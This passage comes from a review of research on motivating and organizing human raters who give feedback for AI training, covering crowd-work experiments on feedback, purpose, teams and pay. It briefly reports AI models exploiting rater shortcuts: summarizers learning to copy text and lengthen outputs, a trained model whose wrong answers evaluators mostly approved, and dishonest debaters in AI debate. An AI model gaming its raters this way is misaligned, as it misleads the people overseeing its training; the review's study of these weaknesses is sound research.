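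Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, tested feedback that workers received during the job. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to write reviews of six products they owned, for $1.50 in total. Some workers got no feedback. Others judged each of their own reviews against a list of criteria, such as whether it compared the product with alternatives. A third group received an expert's assessment, based on the same criteria, while they were still working. The expert then scored everyone's original reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group had written them:

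| Feedback | Workers analyzed | Average score | Change in score per review | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 5.69 | −0.03 | 47% |
| Self-assessment | 20 | 6.35 | +0.25 | 78% |
| Expert assessment | 36 | 6.01 | +0.10 | 61% |

Self-assessment and expert assessment both produced higher scores than no feedback, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Only the self-assessment group improved clearly from one review to the next. This is encouraging because a self-assessment checklist takes almost no expert time, while the expert spent about 60 hours on assessments in one week.

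The dropout figures make the result much less secure. Dow and colleagues suggest that weak workers may have left once they realized that the job involved assessment, as people did under Hata and colleagues' strict accuracy bar. The improvement across reviews suggests that some workers learned, but it rests on 20 people. Several hundred crowd workers who judged the same reviews saw no significant difference between the groups. If a rating project lost 78% of its raters and gained two thirds of a point on a nine-point scale, few managers would consider the feedback a way to keep people engaged.

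A project could still adapt the checklist by asking raters, after a judgment, whether they had checked the sources and read both answers to the end. It should keep the replies out of the rater score. Workers in the experiment rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did, and a bonus for a good self-assessment would encourage raters to rate themselves even higher.

A study at Meta comes closer to AI feedback. Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022), in *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, had crowd workers give written commands to an AI agent in a virtual world of blocks and mark its mistakes, which the researchers used to retrain it. They improved the workers' interface in stages and counted how many language errors they collected per dollar:

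| Version | Tasks completed | Errors collected per dollar, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 1.0 |
| Shorter, clearer instructions | 106 | 1.1 |
| Status messages and compulsory questions about errors | 197 | 2.5 |
| Familiar chat layout and a live "stoplight" score | 191 | 3.1 |
| Bonus tied to the stoplight score | 150 | 3.5 |

The stoplight turned green when a worker gave many commands and worded them differently from one another and from earlier workers' commands. About two thirds of workers reached green when the light only gave feedback, and nearly all did when a bonus depended on it. Workers also said the bonus version was clearer and more enjoyable.

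Each version kept the previous changes, and the light came with a new layout, so the table can't isolate the light's effect. The largest jump came earlier, when the interface began showing workers what the agent was doing and required them to say whether it had understood. Confusion about what to do next may have been a bigger problem than a lack of motivation.

The stoplight is also a rater score, and feedback of this kind supports competence only in the skill it measures. Sun and colleagues needed workers to notice mistakes, but a worker could turn the light green by giving plenty of unusual commands and still miss most of the mistakes that followed. When workers marked a language error, they were right 89% of the time, but they marked only an estimated 43% of the errors.

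### Purpose brought more work but no clear gain in quality

Chandler and Kapelner ran the best test of purpose, with 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India who didn't know they were in an experiment. Everyone had to click on the center of each cell in medical images. Chandler and Kapelner told one group that they were helping cancer researchers find tumor cells, and thanked them. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". They gave a third group the same instruction but warned them that their work would be discarded. Pay began at 10 cents for the first image and fell by a cent per image until it reached 2 cents, so workers had to decide after each image whether to continue.

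| What workers heard | Workers | Labeled at least one image | Labeled five or more | Cells marked precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps cancer research | 845 | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| Nothing about its purpose | 798 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| The work will be discarded | 828 | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Telling people the purpose of the task clearly increased how much work they did. The cancer group labeled about 5.7 images per person recruited, including those who left without labeling any, against 4.7 for the group given no purpose. The cancer group earned slightly less per hour ($1.34 against $1.41) because later images paid less.

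The cancer group was not clearly more precise. Its advantage in the table shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, when Chandler and Kapelner analyzed the images individually and adjusted for country. In the United States alone, the advantage was 3.9 points, at the edge of statistical significance. Labeling more images may even have reduced accuracy, since workers' labels were about 14 points less accurate after their tenth image than on their first five. The researchers suspect that the people who did the most were working too fast.

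Telling workers that nobody would use their labels reduced precision by 7.2 points. These workers still rated the task about as meaningful as workers who were told nothing, so they may have been less precise because they saw no reason to be exact when nobody would check, rather than because the work felt pointless. In a rating project, showing raters that their ratings are used may matter more than describing the work in an inspiring way.

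Chandler and Kapelner warn that their results don't easily extend to longer employment. The effect of a text about cancer that persuades someone to label a fifth image may wear off by the five-thousandth. It is also harder to give AI feedback raters a sense of purpose when managers conceal the client. An honest description might not help either, because in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own.

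### What OpenAI changed between 2019 and 2020

OpenAI's early work on summaries shows what happens when raters and researchers understand a task differently. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected about 60,000 judgments through the data company Scale AI. In each, a rater picked the best of four summaries. The researchers explained the task through written instructions and about 100 examples, and sent raters new requests continuously while the model trained.

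The resulting models, which the researchers called "smart copiers", skipped the irrelevant opening of a text and then copied whole sentences from it. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalize copying. Some labelers also seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, and the models learned to copy.

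A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described the problem as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality labelers were judging. They switched to sending comparisons in large batches and worked much more closely with labelers, training each one with detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room, giving regular feedback and monitoring how often labelers agreed with researchers. They also paid by the hour, which removes the incentive to rush that comes with pay per item.

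In 2020 labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The figure for summaries in the main text of the 2019 paper is 46%, but comparing the two directly would be misleading. Random guessing matches a colleague's choice 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement each group covered:

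| | Labelers with researchers | Researchers with one another |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, four options | 46%, or 28% of the distance | About 60%, or 47% of the distance |
| 2020, two options | 77%, or 54% of the distance | 73%, or 46% of the distance |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the judgments were about equally debatable. The labelers' agreement with the researchers rose from well below that level to roughly match it, a large improvement in how well the two sides understood each other.

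This still isn't a controlled test of closer contact, because OpenAI also changed how it collected comparisons, chose posts with summaries of similar length, recruited through two more companies, and trained models up to nearly nine times larger. The contact combined training, conversation and surveillance, so nobody can say whether labelers became more interested in the work, more skilled at it or more aware of being watched. Length also remained an easy cue. The new models' summaries were longer than the human-written ones, and length accounted for about a third of the advantage that the larger model gained from human feedback.

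OpenAI used a similar approach for InstructGPT, a model it trained to follow a wide range of written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company chose labelers with a screening test, trained them and answered their questions in a chat room. These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. High agreement evidently didn't depend on screening, though screening may have improved the labelers' judgment on sensitive topics, which was one of its aims.

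### What US data workers report about control and training

Many raters describe far less support than OpenAI's chat room provided. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, only 14% said their employer had made completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. Half said this was somewhat unclear, and 36% said it was very unclear. 15% thought their training was highly effective, while 49% called it moderately effective and 36% not effective.

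One worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training and with guidelines that didn't cover many of the AI answers they saw each day. Such a strict standard can support competence only if people know what they did wrong. Another worker, who had rated for several platforms, asked how anyone could improve without learning why a task had been rejected. A business specialist said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down, and that managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of providing a proper appeal.

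Loss of autonomy and loss of competence can go together. A rater at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had learned to judge a chatbot's accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed it. Then her tasks changed without warning. They now differ every day and make little use of what she learned, though that variety might relieve boredom for another rater.

The percentages warrant some caution. The union campaigns to organize these workers, tested the questionnaire on its own members, and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably reached more people with grievances. The summary also overstates one result. It puts the share of workers who "regularly" get tasks they aren't trained for at 87%, but the detailed answers add up to 83% even if once a month counts as regular, and 46% get such tasks at least several times a week.

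Workers also gave answers that don't help the union's case, such as that they liked their flexible hours and the colleagues they had met only online. Journalists and Ter Hoeven's team heard similar complaints about unclear measures. The study can't support its claim that workers' lack of control makes AI systems riskier, because it didn't examine anyone's ratings.

The survey offers a rare indication of how long raters stay. Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and 21% had stayed for more than three years. These figures cover people who were still in touch with the work, so they leave out many who left after a few weeks.

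### Can raters have autonomy and still follow a rating guide?

A developer might reasonably worry that autonomy will undermine the rating guide, which exists to make everyone apply the same standard. Suppose two answers are equally correct and the guide tells raters to prefer the shorter one. If 95% of raters comply, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula learns a reward gap of 2.94 in favor of the shorter answer. If raters follow their own taste and 60% prefer the shorter answer, the gap is only 0.41. A developer that wants concise answers would lose most of its signal, but one that wants to know what people like would learn something the guide would have hidden.

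But most of the autonomy that raters ask for, such as choosing when to work, taking a break or passing on an unfamiliar subject, doesn't affect the rating guide. In self-determination theory, people can also be autonomous while following a rule, if they follow it willingly because they see its point. This is called identified regulation. The theory therefore predicts that raters will apply a guide more faithfully if it gives reasons for its rules, although none of these experiments tested that.

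Raters can also disagree with a guide while still following it. A project could ask them to rate by the guide and separately flag any item where they think it produces the wrong result. This keeps the ratings consistent and shows the developer where its instructions fail. OpenAI's 2019 labelers were told to punish inaccuracy. With a way to flag items, a labeler who noticed that the winning summaries were mostly copied text might have warned the researchers before the model learned to copy. Flagging must not lower a rater's score, or raters will soon stop doing it.

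A guide can make raters only so consistent. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for rating summaries, yet they agreed with one another only 73% of the time when choosing between two summaries. If an employer demands 97% agreement on judgments like these, raters can best meet the target by learning to predict the reviewer's choice, which may mean ignoring their own reading of the answer.

Letting raters choose individual items conflicts with the need for unbiased feedback. If people pick the political questions they care about, the training signal on each question will come from those with the strongest views on it, and no guide can fully correct for that. A sensible compromise is to let raters choose their hours and the fields they know, then assign items within those fields at random.

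## Does putting raters in teams help?

Feedback raters mostly work alone, even on projects with thousands of raters. Teams could keep them in the work longer, since connection to other people is one of the basic needs in self-determination theory. Teams could also improve their judgments, because one rater may spot an invented citation that the others missed. But teammates can copy one another, in which case a developer pays three people for what is really one person's opinion. The closest long-running experiment comes from political forecasting.

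### Two seasons of forecasting alone or together

In 2011 a US government agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, launched a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to run experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two seasons, which lasted eight to ten months each and covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012.

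The project recruited through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science blogs. Applicants needed a degree and had to complete about two hours of tests, which probably deterred people with only a passing interest. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who forecast at least 25 questions in a season received a flat payment of $150 in the first season and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The only reward for accuracy was status, through leaderboards that showed the best 10% of scores in each group.

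The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of others' forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that shared news and arguments on a website. They also gave some people in each group about 45 minutes of training. The more effective of two courses taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. Teams also got advice on explaining forecasts and criticizing them constructively, so their results include its effect.

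Every forecaster aimed for a low Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and 0.60 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

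These are the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

| How people worked | Season 1, untrained | Season 1, trained | Season 2, untrained | Season 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | – | – |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Among untrained forecasters, those in teams had scores about 18% lower (more accurate) than those working alone in both seasons. Training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8 to 10%. Both advantages remained after the researchers allowed for how early people forecast and how often they updated. Team members who commented more were also somewhat more accurate, though this may be because keen people both comment more and forecast better. Teams answered fewer questions than people working alone and revised their forecasts slightly more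 often. If raters behaved the same way, a developer would get fewer ratings, but raters would take more care over each one.

Only 7% of participants dropped out during the first season and 3% during the second. These figures exclude people who finished one season and skipped the next. Of the 1,648 people who started the second season, 86%, or about 1,400, had taken part before. The first season started with 2,246 people, so more than a third of them had left. Mellers and colleagues give one attrition figure per season for all participants combined, so we can't tell whether people stayed longer in teams than alone.

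For the second season, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about 2% of the total, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. They scored 0.19 in the middle weeks, compared with 0.28 for trained people in ordinary teams. Superforecasters answered 95 questions each and made nearly eight forecasts per question, while ordinary team members answered 61 and made fewer than two forecasts per question. Mellers (2015) also reports, in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, that top forecasters did not slip back toward the average in either of two consecutive years. If they had mostly been lucky, they would have.

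It is hard to say how much of this came from teamwork, because no equally good group worked alone for comparison. Personal ability clearly mattered. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training and teamwork. The title of superforecaster may also have motivated people.

All these scores describe the average individual. A developer that collects several ratings of the same answer cares about the combined verdict, and people who have talked to each other may all make the same mistake. In one question, forecasters had to predict whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. That December, a Chinese fisherman unexpectedly stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse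 than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. This was one unlucky question out of 199, but a developer should check whether pooled ratings improve as much as individual ones.

### Could the same method find "superjudges"?

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed a similar research program to find, train or assemble "superjudges" of AI outputs. They wanted these judges for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The judge has to follow the arguments but doesn't have to think of them, so a careful person might reach the right answer to a question she couldn't have answered alone.

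Debate depends heavily on the judge. An honest debater can win by exposing the other side's errors if the judge drops mistaken beliefs once someone points them out. But if she welcomes anything that confirms her prejudices, the AI systems learn to confirm them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only with judges above some level of ability. They therefore wanted to know whether some people are reliably better judges, whether training helps, and whether teams outperform individuals.

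The comparison with forecasting is weakest when it comes to identifying good raters. Forecasting questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and then events determined the answers. Forecasters saw their scores and could learn from them. No later event will show which of two condolence letters was better, and if raters disagree about tone because readers do, there may be no single right answer.

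Irving and Askell recognized this problem and suggested starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't. In one informal game, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it showed, while the judge could see only one pixel revealed by each player. The honest player usually won. Experiments like this can identify people who are good at judging arguments about photographs. A developer would still need evidence that the same people are good at judging medical advice, and Irving and Askell list whether this skill transfers between topics as an open question.

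In some subjects, a developer can check an answer more directly by running the code, looking up the citation or asking a specialist to spend a day on it. Comparing raters only with each other is a poor substitute because it can favor raters who take the same shortcut.

Another difficulty is having enough raters. Irving and Askell thought that training an advanced system might take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgments. If a project kept only the best 2% of 10,000 raters, those 200 people would each have to make 50,000 judgments to reach ten million. At five minutes per judgment, that would take each of them about two years of full-time work. The best raters would probably be more useful training others and reviewing difficult cases, and Irving and Askell suggest giving better judges more weight or a supervisory role.

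Their early trials also suggest that conversation can expose misunderstandings. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson sided with the dishonest debater because of a misunderstanding about the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, on a different question, the organizers let the judge interrupt and ask questions, and every judge who saw the exchange picked the honest side. Two debates among colleagues are weak evidence, but raters can also misread a request, and a rater working alone may never discover the mistake.

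### Paid workers in pairs

Forecasters had months to get to know their teams, but crowd workers usually have minutes, so designers have tried simpler ways of linking them. Feyisetan's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Addressing Challenges in Gamified Paid Microtask Crowdsourcing Using Furtherance Incentives*, which has a chapter based on work with Elena Simperl, describes an image-labeling game that paired strangers. The partners saw the same picture and had to type matching tags without talking to each other. Workers earned the payment after tagging one image in some versions and 11 in others, but could carry on for as long as they liked.

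In another version, the software warned a worker when their partner was about to quit. A worker who hadn't yet earned the payment could send a message asking the partner to stay, and a worker who had already earned it could suggest they keep playing for fun.

| Version | Images needed for payment | Tags per person | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 54 | 29% |
| In pairs | 1 | 132 | 35% |
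| Alone | 11 | 54 | 14% |
| In pairs | 11 | 218 | 26% |
| In pairs, with messages | 11 | 312 | 29% |

Pairing workers greatly increased the amount of work done, but the agreement figures are weaker evidence of quality because partners' answers had to match. A worker who saw a beagle was better off typing "dog", since a partner was more likely to type it too. Raters who had to agree on a winner before moving on would have a similar reason to judge by whatever they expected their partner to notice, such as length.

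The messages worked partly through sympathy and guilt, since a worker who left could cost a stranger the payment. These feelings might help someone through a dull stretch of work, but over months they could also keep tired raters working when they should stop.

### Guilds that grade their own members

A group of workers could also take over part of the manager's job. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) borrowed this idea from medieval craft guilds, which trained their members and vouched for their skill. They randomly assigned 300 Mechanical Turk workers to either a guild or an ordinary arrangement for two weeks.

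Everyone in the guild started at level 1. The software picked some of each member's tasks at random, removed the member's name and paid someone one level higher to review the work. Reviewers said whether it was below, at or above the standard for the member's level, and suggested improvements. Members moved up or down according to the average of their last ten reviews, and the platform recommended higher pay for higher levels. Members also reviewed each other's reviews, to discourage unfair marking. In the comparison group, people wrote similar reviews, but nobody received them and they didn't affect anyone's level.

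Whiting and colleagues then checked everyone's accuracy on tasks with known answers. In the guild, workers' average review scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the comparison group the correlation was 0.18, which could be chance. Guild reviewers were also stricter, giving an average score of 2.5 out of 4, compared with 3.0 in the other group. The researchers concluded that people review more carefully when a colleague's standing depends on it.

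The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With groups of this size, the difference between correlations of 0.36 and 0.18 could be due to chance. Even at 0.36, reviews accounted for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. But the workers' approval rates on Mechanical Turk had no detectable relationship to accuracy, so peer review may still improve on what employers already use.

A better rater score also doesn't guarantee a better training signal. Guild members may have worked more accurately than the comparison group, but the evidence was inconclusive (P = 0.07), and they completed fewer tasks each (87 versus 113). Reviewers in this study judged small tasks with clear answers, but a chatbot's argument that misleads a rater may also mislead the reviewer.

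The guild was also less friendly than its designers had expected. Members of the comparison group tended to sympathize with each other's complaints on the forum, while guild members gave practical advice. Guild reviews were shorter and blunter. One member suspected that level 2 reviewers marked harshly to prove they deserved their rank, and a few others disliked having their reputation depend on colleagues. Whiting and colleagues warn that the top levels could become an oligarchy over a longer period. In a rating project, a handful of early members could then decide what counts as a good answer.

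### What copying does to a majority vote

Suppose three raters compare the same two responses, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If the second and third raters copy the first, the majority is right only when the first rater is, which is 70% of the time. The same is true if only the second rater copies the first, because the two of them always outvote the third, however carefully that person has read the responses.

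Copying also makes the data look better. Three independent raters with this accuracy would be unanimous on 37% of items, while three raters who follow the first are unanimous on all of them. A manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the copying team, and one who pays for agreement would encourage more copying.

Independence helps only if raters are right more often than not. On items where a shortcut cue leaves each rater right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among three independent raters is right 35% of the time. Irving and Askell also point out that majority votes can make weakly bad judgments worse. Such cases are the best argument for letting raters talk, because a vote doesn't share the reasons behind their opinions.

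Suppose three lawyers rate an answer that cites a nonexistent court case. Each has a 30% chance of looking up the case, and anyone who doesn't look it up approves the answer. In a majority vote, the answer fails only if at least two lawyers look up the case, which happens 22% of the time. If they talk before voting, one lawyer who looked it up can show the others, and there is a 66% chance that at least one did.

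This calculation assumes that the lawyer can prove the point in a minute and the others listen. When the disagreement is about taste or a long chain of reasoning, the most confident or senior person may win instead. Mellers and colleagues list several failures from earlier research, including information cascades, in which people follow those who spoke before them. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member knows.

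Having raters answer on their own before they discuss can prevent some of this. Irving and Askell describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which people first answered questions about text separately. Those who disagreed then discussed the question in pairs and could change their answers. This keeps the independent opinions and limits discussion to disagreements. It can't correct an error that everyone made, so a project should also have raters discuss some items they agreed on.

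Whether this improves AI training is unknown. UK AISI lists discussion before rating among its open research questions and cites earlier work in which discussion had an unusually large effect on a group's accuracy.

### Free-riding and collusion

Raters in a team can free-ride by leaving the reading to teammates. Shared pay makes this more tempting, because if five raters split a team bonus equally, a rater whose extra care adds $1 to the bonus receives only 20 cents of it. Paying raters according to their individual contributions restores the incentive, provided the employer can measure those contributions and the team accepts the resulting split. *Paying Crowd Workers for Collaborative Work* (d'Eon, Goh and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of dividing payment for audio transcription on Mechanical Turk. Workers could tell fair divisions from unfair ones, though they leaned toward those that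 paid them more. Fair pay may have raised effort slightly.

The Good Judgment Project avoided most of this problem by paying everyone a flat amount and showing individual scores alongside team scores. But its forecasters wanted to take part, and probably few depended on the $150 a season. Raters who need the money may respond differently to flat pay.

Raters who collude to raise their scores are gaming the system. Three raters with a private chat could agree to always pick the first response on the screen. They would always agree with each other, but if the software shuffled the responses, they would choose the better one only half the time. Raters who review each other's work could also trade high marks. Whiting and colleagues made this harder by hiding names and choosing work at random, though people who talk outside the platform could still describe their tasks to each other. Banning conversation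 would remove one way to collude, but it would also remove most of the help and company that teams provide.

### Team rules worth trying

The most useful rule is to have each rater record a private rating, with a short reason, before seeing anyone else's. The team can then discuss the items they disagreed on, and each person can submit a second rating without having to agree. A developer should keep both sets. If the second ratings are more accurate than the first on items with a known answer, discussion is helping. If they are only more uniform, the team is probably deferring to its most outspoken member.

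Teams also need some instruction in how to disagree, since the forecasting teams that did well had received it. Pay should not depend on teammates giving the same answer. If raters review each other, the guild experiment supports anonymous reviews of randomly chosen work, with real consequences for the person reviewed. Occasionally shuffling team members might keep a small group from developing its own standard, though none of these experiments tested that.

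The evidence comes from forecasts, image tags and other small online tasks, not ratings of AI outputs, and most of it covers minutes or weeks. OpenAI's summary labelers did rate AI outputs and shared a chat room with researchers, but the company made too many other changes at the same time to isolate the room's effect.

A developer could run the missing experiment at modest cost by randomly assigning new raters to work alone, to rate privately and then discuss, or to discuss from the start. The developer would need to follow them for several months and include some answers with errors that specialists had already confirmed. By counting how many raters remained in each group at the end, the developer could also learn whether teams keep raters longer, which the forecasting tournament's published attrition figures don't show.

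## Does higher pay or pay for performance produce better ratings?

Crowd workers say money is their main reason for making an effort, so a developer that wants better ratings might pay more for them. Whether this works depends partly on what raters have to do to earn the extra money.

A rater who spends six minutes on each comparison earns the same at $15 an hour as at $1.50 per comparison. If she starts skimming and finishes each one in four minutes, she earns $22.50 an hour when paid per comparison, but still $15 when paid by the hour. An hourly wage also pays her for time she spends not working, which is one reason employers who pay by the hour monitor their raters' time. Doubling either rate makes the job more attractive but doesn't make careful work pay better than careless work. A performance bonus, which is extra pay that depends on the rater's score, can make careful work pay better,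 but only for the kinds of care that the score measures.

### Higher pay bought more work

The best-known evidence on the level of pay comes from two Mechanical Turk experiments that Mason and Watts published in 2009. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The researchers attributed this to anchoring, in which people judge what work is worth by what they are paid for it. Workers who were paid more thought the task deserved more, so they were no more motivated than workers who were paid less. A rater whose pay rises from $40 an hour to $50 may likewise soon regard $50 as the normal rate.

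The payment scheme mattered more than the amount. Workers on a quota, who are paid for completing a set amount of work, did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate. In a rating project, this might mean paying $15 for a finished batch of ten comparisons instead of $1.50 each. A quota could backfire late in a shift, though, because a tired rater who has finished eight comparisons has a strong reason to rush the last two.

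Outside crowd work, the economist Edward Lazear studied a car-glass company that switched from an hourly wage to payment for each unit installed. Workers' performance improved significantly, according to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015). Feedback raters would probably also produce more under such a scheme, but no customer would come back to complain about a bad rating, as one would about a leaking windshield. OpenAI's choice to pay its summary labelers by the hour therefore looks sensible, though the company didn't test it separately.

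### Fourteen ways to motivate an untrained rater

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared many more schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, fourteen in all, some financial, some social or psychological, and some a mixture. According to their summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and two schemes raised that by almost half an answer, or nearly a quarter. One cut workers' pay when they disagreed with others. The other was the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule under which people also predict others' answers. Purely social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect.

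Both successful schemes made workers think about other people's answers, which may have prompted them to reconsider their own. But testing so many schemes also raises the chance that one will seem to work by luck. If thirteen useless schemes each had an independent 5% chance of appearing to beat the control group, at least one would do so 49% of the time. Penalizing disagreement may improve answers to factual questions, but it would be risky for comparisons of AI responses, because raters who all prefer the longer response would rarely disagree and so would rarely be penalized.

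Ordinary performance bonuses had little effect in this experiment, but they were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. Ho and colleagues suspected that the bonuses were too small and set out to test when bonuses improve quality.

### Why a flat raise sometimes improves quality

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn a basic payment of 50 cents. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did, while others learned that they would get it only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found. The researchers also told half the workers in each group that finding a single error would guarantee the basic payment.

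The table shows the average number of errors found, relative to workers who got neither a bonus nor a guarantee:

| Extra pay | No guarantee | Basic payment guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | About 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | No significant change from +1.3 |

Without the guarantee, a flat raise improved quality as much as a performance bonus. The bonus was much cheaper, however, because only about 47% of workers earned it. It cost about 36 cents per additional error found, compared with 77 cents for the flat raise.

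This seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that Mechanical Turk workers always fear rejection, since an employer can refuse to pay for work it considers poor. In their model, a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that maximizes:

p × P(basic pay | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

In this formula, p is the basic payment, b is the bonus, the probabilities are the worker's own guesses, and c(q) is the least money she would accept for the effort. Suppose she thinks careful work would raise her chance of getting paid from 70% to 90%. Being careful is then worth 10 cents to her if the job pays 50 cents, and 30 cents if it pays $1.50. If she wants at least 20 cents for the extra effort, she will be careful only at the higher pay. The researchers suggest that higher pay did not have this effect in earlier studies because the tasks were easy or the instructions had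 already shown workers how much work was enough.

The guarantee should have removed the fear, and workers who got it did find fewer errors. But judging from the figures, the flat dollar led workers with guaranteed pay to find about 1.5 more errors, although the model predicts no effect for them. Ho and colleagues did not test that difference. Perhaps some workers didn't believe the guarantee, or they worked harder because they felt well treated.

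Many feedback raters are also unsure what they have to do to keep their jobs, so higher pay may make them more careful because they have more to lose. A developer could remove much of that uncertainty by telling them what it expects, which costs less than a raise. But the standard should be serious, because in this experiment telling workers that one error was enough made them do worse.

### Surprise raises and small bonuses

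A raise might also improve work because it comes as a pleasant surprise. On oDesk, a site for longer freelance jobs, Gilchrist and colleagues found that people who accepted a job at $3 an hour and then unexpectedly got $4 did better work than people promised either rate from the start. Ho and colleagues tested for the same effect with a second task, in which workers judged whether two pictures were identical. They randomly assigned 800 people to four pay schemes: 50 cents, $1.50, 50 cents plus a surprise dollar, or 50 cents plus a dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right.

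The surprise dollar and the $1.50 offer improved accuracy by similar amounts, so the surprise seems to have added nothing. The performance bonus beat all the other offers. But these jobs took under nine minutes on average, while the oDesk jobs lasted about three hours and may have given people more reason to return a favor. Raters on long projects are more like the oDesk workers. They are also more likely to have had an unpleasant surprise, such as the lower rate Mercor offered its video taggers. None of these experiments tested how a pay cut affects quality.

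Bonuses also had to be large enough to notice. In another proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues found that a 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, and that each extra dollar of bonus led workers to find 1.4 more errors on average. Most of the gain came before the bonus reached a dollar. The exact standard for earning the bonus mattered less, as long as it wasn't too high. For an expert earning $100 an hour, the same percentage bonus as the 5-cent one would be $10 an hour, which many developers would probably consider generous.

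### A bonus helps only if trying harder helps

Ho and colleagues then repeated the comparison on two more tasks, copying out handwriting and transcribing short clips of speakers with heavy accents. The dollar bonus had no significant effect on either. To find out why, they looked at people on fixed pay and checked whether those who took longer did better:

| Task | Link between time and quality on fixed pay | Effect of a $1 bonus |
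|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | 0.42 more errors per extra minute | Better work |
| Comparing pictures | 0.17 more correct pairs per extra minute | Better work |
| Copying handwriting | None detected | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | None detected | No significant effect |

People copying handwriting already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. People transcribing speech got only 75.4% right and still did no better with a bonus, probably because they couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

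The researchers recommend running a small trial on fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether slower workers do better. A developer could do this for each type of rating, but differences in expertise may distort the results. For example, a cardiologist may judge an answer about heart drugs faster and better than a general practitioner, which would hide any benefit from taking more time. Comparing each rater's own quick and slow judgments would reduce this problem, though people also spend longer on harder items.

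Effort improves some kinds of AI feedback. A rater who checks all six citations in an answer will catch more invented ones than a rater who checks two. But a bonus can't help much if raters lack the necessary knowledge or time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, yet after the model's training they still approved most of its wrong answers on the reading task. Another ten minutes per answer would probably have helped them more than a doubled bonus.

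### What happened when people worked with a chatbot

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tried a bonus on a task closer to AI feedback. People answered multiple-choice exam questions, first alone and then with a chatbot's help. In one pilot, 100 people received $5 for the whole task. In another, 60 people received $5 plus a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, up to $1.30.

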